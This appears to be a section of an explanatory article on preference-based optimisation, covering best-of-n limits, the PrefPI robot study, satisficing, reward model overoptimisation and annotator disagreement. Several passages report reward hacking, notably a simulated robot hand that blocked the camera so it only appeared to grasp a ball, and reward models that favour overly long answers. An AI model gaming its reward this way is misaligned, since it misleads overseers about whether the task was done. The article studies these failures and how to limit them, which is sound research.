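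Showing more candidates helps, but less and less. If utilities follow a bell curve, the best of 4 candidates is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turned this into a limit on what M comparisons can achieve. They involve at most 2M candidates, so the expected gain over a typical candidate is at most

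σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of utility and p is the share of candidates that suit the request. If every candidate suits it, the limit is 3.3σ for 100 comparisons, 4.5σ for 10,000 and 5.4σ for a million. Doubling the limit for 10 comparisons would take about 97,000.

The proof assumes that one candidate's utility gives no information about another's, so a candidate nobody has compared has average expected utility. In practice, good candidates often resemble each other, so a program can produce new candidates similar to the winners and ask for comparisons of those.

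### Moving the generator

Interactive evolution and RLHF both change the generator between rounds. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, tested how far this can take a robot beyond anything it did at the start. Their robot runs on a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task 30 to 50 times.
2. The user picks the preferred 40% of the successful runs.
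3. The network trains on all the successful runs so far, and also on the preferred runs with a marker added to the instruction.
4. In the next round, the network calculates each movement with and without the marker, and multiplies the difference by five.

The last step, called classifier-free guidance, lets the robot go beyond the runs it has learned from. Suppose it lifts a cube to 15 cm on average in all successful runs and to 16 cm in the preferred ones. If both sets of heights follow bell curves of the same width, an idealised version of the method multiplies the 1 cm difference by 5 and centres the next round on 15 + 5 × (16 − 15) = 20 cm. The real method exaggerates small movements rather than the final height, so its effect is harder to predict.

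Copying the preferred runs without exaggeration would soon stall. The top 40% of a bell curve average 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, but their spread is only 56% of the original. If the distribution of heights stayed bell-shaped, exact copying could raise the average by only about 2.2 of the original standard deviations, however many rounds were run. In Rho and colleagues' tests, copying barely changed the robot's behaviour when the goal was something new. But it worked slightly better than PrefPI on two of three tasks where the robot already succeeded half the time and only had to succeed more often.

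| Test | Change | Runs judged |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot, finish sooner | 19.8 s to 10.8 s | 150 |
| Real robot, lift the cube higher | 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm | 150 |
| Real robot, throw the cube further | 4.5 times as far | 30 per round |
| Simulated robot, finish sooner | 25% to 38% faster | Up to 400 |
| Simulated robot, lift a bowl higher | 65% higher | Up to 320 |
| Simulated robot, push a plate further | 106% further | Up to 200 |

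The real robot still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most rounds. In most simulated tests, success also stayed above 90% in the early rounds, but more aggressive steering lowered it by 20% to 30%.

In simulation, the preferences came from measurements. For the bowl, for example, the program ranked successful runs by the greatest height they reached. Rho and colleagues don't say whether a person or a measurement ranked the real robot's runs, but those runs could have been ranked using a stopwatch or ruler. The results therefore show how far relative judgements can change a robot's behaviour, but not whether the method can learn a preference that nobody can measure.

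The speed test used little feedback. Picking 12 runs out of 30 gives at most about 26 bits of information, so the five rounds gave at most 132 bits, slightly less than 150 error-free pairwise comparisons could give. However, the robot first needed 100 demonstrations of the task. Before those it never succeeded, so there were no successful runs to choose between.

Steering also went further when the robot's early behaviour was more varied. Rho and colleagues trained two versions of a simulated robot on demonstrations with an average height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm for one version and from 14 to 16 cm for the other. After steering, the more varied version reached about 24 cm and succeeded more than 85% of the time, while the other reached about 20 cm and succeeded about half the time. If all the runs are nearly the same, the preferred ones hardly differ from the rest,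 so the method has little difference to exaggerate.

### Stopping at "good enough"

People often stop a search long before the generator reaches its limit. Psychologists call this satisficing. *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (2024) describes it as setting a level that would be good enough, stopping on reaching it or after a certain number of tries, and adjusting the level if necessary.

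An "I'm satisfied" button shows that a candidate is good enough for the person, which comparisons alone can't do. It also makes the length of a search depend on the person's standards. Suppose each round shows four new candidates, and the candidates don't get better from one round to the next. Someone who would accept one candidate in five needs 1.7 rounds on average, while someone who would accept one in 50 needs about 13.

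The expertise study by Ou, Mayer and Butz partly matches this pattern. Sixty people, 20 per task, edited photos, summarised articles or simplified 3D models by ranking four candidates per round until they were satisfied. The researchers split each group of 20 into three levels of experience. They concluded that novices reached expert-level quality, while more experienced people went on for longer and ended up less satisfied.

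In the fuller results in Ou's thesis, the difference in satisfaction was significant across the three tasks, but the difference in the number of rounds was significant only for photos. "Expert" is also too strong a term, because nobody in the photo or 3D groups rated themselves an expert, and only one person in each chose the next level down, "experienced".

The claim about quality is even weaker, because it rests mainly on finding no significant differences between groups of six or seven people. For summaries, none of the quality measures improved significantly over the rounds, so novices and experienced people may have ended with similar results because nobody's feedback made much difference. Including a group that gave random answers would have tested this. For photos, the study used measures such as brightness and contrast, which show how a picture changed but not whether it got better.

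Some searches never produce a satisfactory result. Ou also followed two professional 3D artists who used a similar system at work for three months. Of the 134 searches that went beyond the first round, only 16 produced a satisfactory result, compared with 97 of 200 in a laboratory version with 20 people. One artist had sometimes stopped giving high scores after deciding on a different objective. An artist also found it frustrating to see worse candidates after a fairly good one. Ou suggests letting people save earlier candidates and return to them, which would at least preserve the best result so far.

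### Results that only look right

Stopping when a result looks good is reasonable if the person can see everything that matters. OpenAI's 2017 post about the backflip experiment describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The annotators compared video clips from that one camera and rewarded this behaviour.

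Suppose that early in training, one run in 100 grasps the ball and two in 100 only appear to. If annotators can't tell them apart, two-thirds of the runs they reward are fakes. Asking more people would not help, because they would all see the same view. The search also makes the problem worse over time if faking a grasp is easier to learn than grasping.

One of the artists in Ou's study made a similar mistake without being misled by the program, giving the top score to a simplified wheel that looked fine from the front but had faulty geometry at the back. In another case, an artist gave two identical models of a head scores of 4 and 1 in the same round, so people don't always judge a candidate carefully even when they can see it.

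A better view can prevent some of these errors. OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. For 3D models, Ou proposed highlighting what had changed since the last round, but did not test this. The artists could already inspect the whole model and that was not enough, so the program should show the back of the wheel automatically.

### Optimising a reward model too hard

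A reward model can also go wrong when every comparison it learned from is correct. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human annotators with a large reward model, whose score they treated as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's error-free choices, then optimised responses for a small model's score and checked them with the large model.

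The simplest way to optimise is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell, following the formula

true gain = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen responses have moved from what the language model would normally write. When the best of n responses is chosen, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the formula's results with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration.

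| Responses to choose from, n | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall that followed a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

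For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to favour particular kinds of response. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are usually better and give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Ordinary random errors can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true utility plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, but a higher score still predicts a better response.

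The fall in true quality is therefore not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. It also cites work showing that true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the reward model's errors.

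More comparisons reduce over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' reward models were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't help, but collecting four times as many did.

Aouad and colleagues used their theory to calculate that optimisation should stop at a KL divergence of roughly ln(pM), the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a request. With 300 relevant comparisons, that is 5.7, about the same divergence as from choosing the best of 800 responses. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 2.3. In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on the square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true gain.

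The annotator in these experiments was again a large reward model. Using a model is a good way to study the errors that come from learning a score, but it can't show the effect of errors that human annotators share. If human annotators reward a fake grasp, a reward model that copies them perfectly will reward it too.

Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment showed the drawback of collecting all the comparisons at the start. Collecting new comparisons during training lets annotators judge the responses that exploit the reward model's errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each further round helps less.

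### When annotators don't know which is better

Sometimes people can see everything about two candidates and still not know which is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied this with AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by a language model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues treated the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one.

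Before the discussions, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues credit both the discussions and the filter for confidence, but their full results give little evidence that discussion alone helped. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell slightly, to 49%, after the discussions. Among strongly confident preferences it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, the rise could easily be due to chance.

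The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. They took a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair, often from different people, and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe pairs selected for having a clear winner, so agreement on ordinary pairs would be lower.

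Even 83% agreement doesn't show how often the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. The recorded discussions give some idea of what would help.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and how practical the work is | 21% |
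| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how closely a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Clearer texts, summaries of earlier work and a check for misreading might resolve about a third of these disagreements. Resolving those that come from different expectations requires an experiment, or at least annotators who know the particular technique well. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrower areas. Disagreements that come from different weights are about values, so pooling the answers runs into the same problem as with any mixed population.

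Language models might provide some of this help, but the models in the study were poor substitutes for the researchers' judgement. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, only just above chance. The study didn't test whether a model could help researchers judge better, for example by pointing out a passage they had misread.

### Fixed constraints beside the preferences

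A program can check some requirements without comparisons, such as whether a simulated hand is touching the ball or whether a 3D model has a hole in it. These checks can still miss something important, as the score for the itch-scratching robot did.

Another kind of constraint limits how far a language model can move from its starting point. Gao and colleagues added a penalty for KL divergence during reinforcement learning and found that it had much the same effect as stopping earlier. For a given distance from the starting point, the penalty did not raise the true score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

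Rho and colleagues used task success as a constraint by ranking only successful runs, so a robot that drops the cube quickly isn't ranked highly for speed. Success still fell in some tests, because the filter applies only to past runs and the next runs exaggerate the movements beyond those that had succeeded. In the worst case, a simulated robot whose early runs were almost identical succeeded only about 30% of the time. A rival method that trained a reward model changed that robot's behaviour more and kept its success rate higher, but did worse than their method, PrefPI, on the other two tasks in that comparison.

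It would be safer to test each new version of the robot and return to the previous one if success falls below a set level, such as 90%, but the user would then lose some of the change they wanted. In most of the simulated tests with the larger robot model, about half of the total change came in the early rounds, when success was still above 90%.
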